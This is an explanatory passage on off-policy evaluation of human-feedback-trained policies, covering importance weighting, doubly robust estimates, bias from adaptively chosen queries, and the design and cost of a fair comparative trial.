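*Off-policy evaluation* uses labels on one policy's outputs to estimate how well another policy would do. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's value as the probability that raters prefer the first response in a list it generates. Suppose the only possible responses to the Paris prompt are Notre-Dame and the countryside, so every list contains both, and raters prefer Notre-Dame 73% of the time. The trained policy puts Notre-Dame first with probability 47.5%, so its value is 0.73 × 0.475 + 0.27 × 0.525, or 49%. The original policy's value is 38.5%, and the old labels are enough to calculate both values.

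With more possible responses, the two policies would generate different lists. Bhargava and colleagues compare three ways to correct for this. The first fits a reward model to the log and uses it to predict the new policy's value, which fails if the reward model is wrong. The second applies importance weights to the logged lists, which needs no reward model but gives very noisy estimates when the policies differ a lot. The third starts from the reward model's prediction and uses the weighted labels to correct its errors, so it is unbiased if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are correct. Bhargava and colleagues also reduce the noise by ignoring the order in which the old policy listed the responses, which doesn't affect raters' preferences.

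Such estimates require knowing how likely the logged system was to choose each option. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to reconstruct these probabilities for a chatbot that seven students used. They evaluated only two choices, which tool to use and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and trained classifiers to estimate the probability of each option. For tools, the classifier's probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability is 30% and the estimate is 14%, an outcome gets more than twice its proper weight.

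Users had rated only 280 of 350 turns, so Ozolcer and Bae also had to estimate who leaves ratings. They capped the weights at 50. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, but its 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped with the interval for never using one. The average also did not show a possible harm to people who knew little about health information but were confident in their abilities, whose satisfaction was much lower with constant tool use. With seven users in four groups, this finding is only a reason to investigate further.

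Even good records can't make up for poor coverage, because reweighting can't supply a label for a response the old policy never gave. For robots, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage using the errors of a value function, which predicts future reward. For each candidate value function, it divides the mean squared inconsistency between successive predictions on the new policy's behaviour by the same quantity on the logged behaviour, then takes the largest ratio. This ratio is large if the predictions could be badly wrong in places the log hardly covers, but when it is small, the log permits an accurate evaluation even if the new policy visits some states more often than the old one did.

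Labels from an online run need extra care because earlier answers influenced which queries came later, which can bias averages. Suppose raters approve of a kind of response half the time. The platform asks about it once, and asks again only if the first answer was approval. Half the time, the record is a single disapproval, so the approval rate is 0%. Otherwise, it contains one approval and a second answer that is equally likely to be approval or disapproval, so the approval rate is 75% on average. The expected approval rate is therefore 37.5% instead of 50%.

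The platform can avoid this bias by always leaving some chance of a second query and recording that chance. If it asks again after a disapproval with probability 0.2, an analyst can count each of those second answers five times and divide the total by the number of planned queries. Researchers can also train other reward models on the same labels. This fairly compares ways to fit a reward model to those labels, but it doesn't compare ways of choosing queries, because all the models learn from the same ones.

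### A fair trial

A fair trial compares complete feedback loops, with every run starting from the same policy, drawing on the same pool of prompts, and having the same limits on labels and computing time. One arm should be offline, with all its labels collected on the starting policy's outputs, to show what collecting labels during training adds. Each arm should also have the same budget for tuning its settings. If a team tried 30 configurations with human labels and reports only the best, the labels from the other 29 should count toward that budget. Teams can use fewer human labels by choosing settings with simulated raters first.

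Researchers should assign raters to runs at random and keep them there. If the same raters saw both methods' outputs, one method's policy could affect the labels for the other's, since trainers of the virtual dog judged a step by what they had seen before. All runs should take place over the same period so that changes in the workforce affect them equally.

A separate group of raters then judges the final policies on new prompts, without knowing which method produced which response. The researchers should decide in advance when to test, and include a test well after they collect the last label. They should not use the evaluation raters' answers to pick each method's best checkpoint. If a policy that is better on average could still harm some users, the trial also needs enough comparisons from each group of users to detect that harm.

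Suppose the trial compares two methods, with ten runs of each and 6,000 labels per run. At two minutes per label, training takes 4,000 hours of rating. Comparing the ten pairs of final policies 500 times each adds 167 hours. At $20 an hour, the total is about $83,000 before computing costs. With the same variation between runs as before, this trial has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 53.3%. Detecting a 52% win rate with the same probability would take nearly three times as many runs.

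The report should give the results of every run, including those that crashed or collapsed, and performance at several label counts. It should also state the waiting time and staleness of the labels, the raters' hours and pay, and the computing time.
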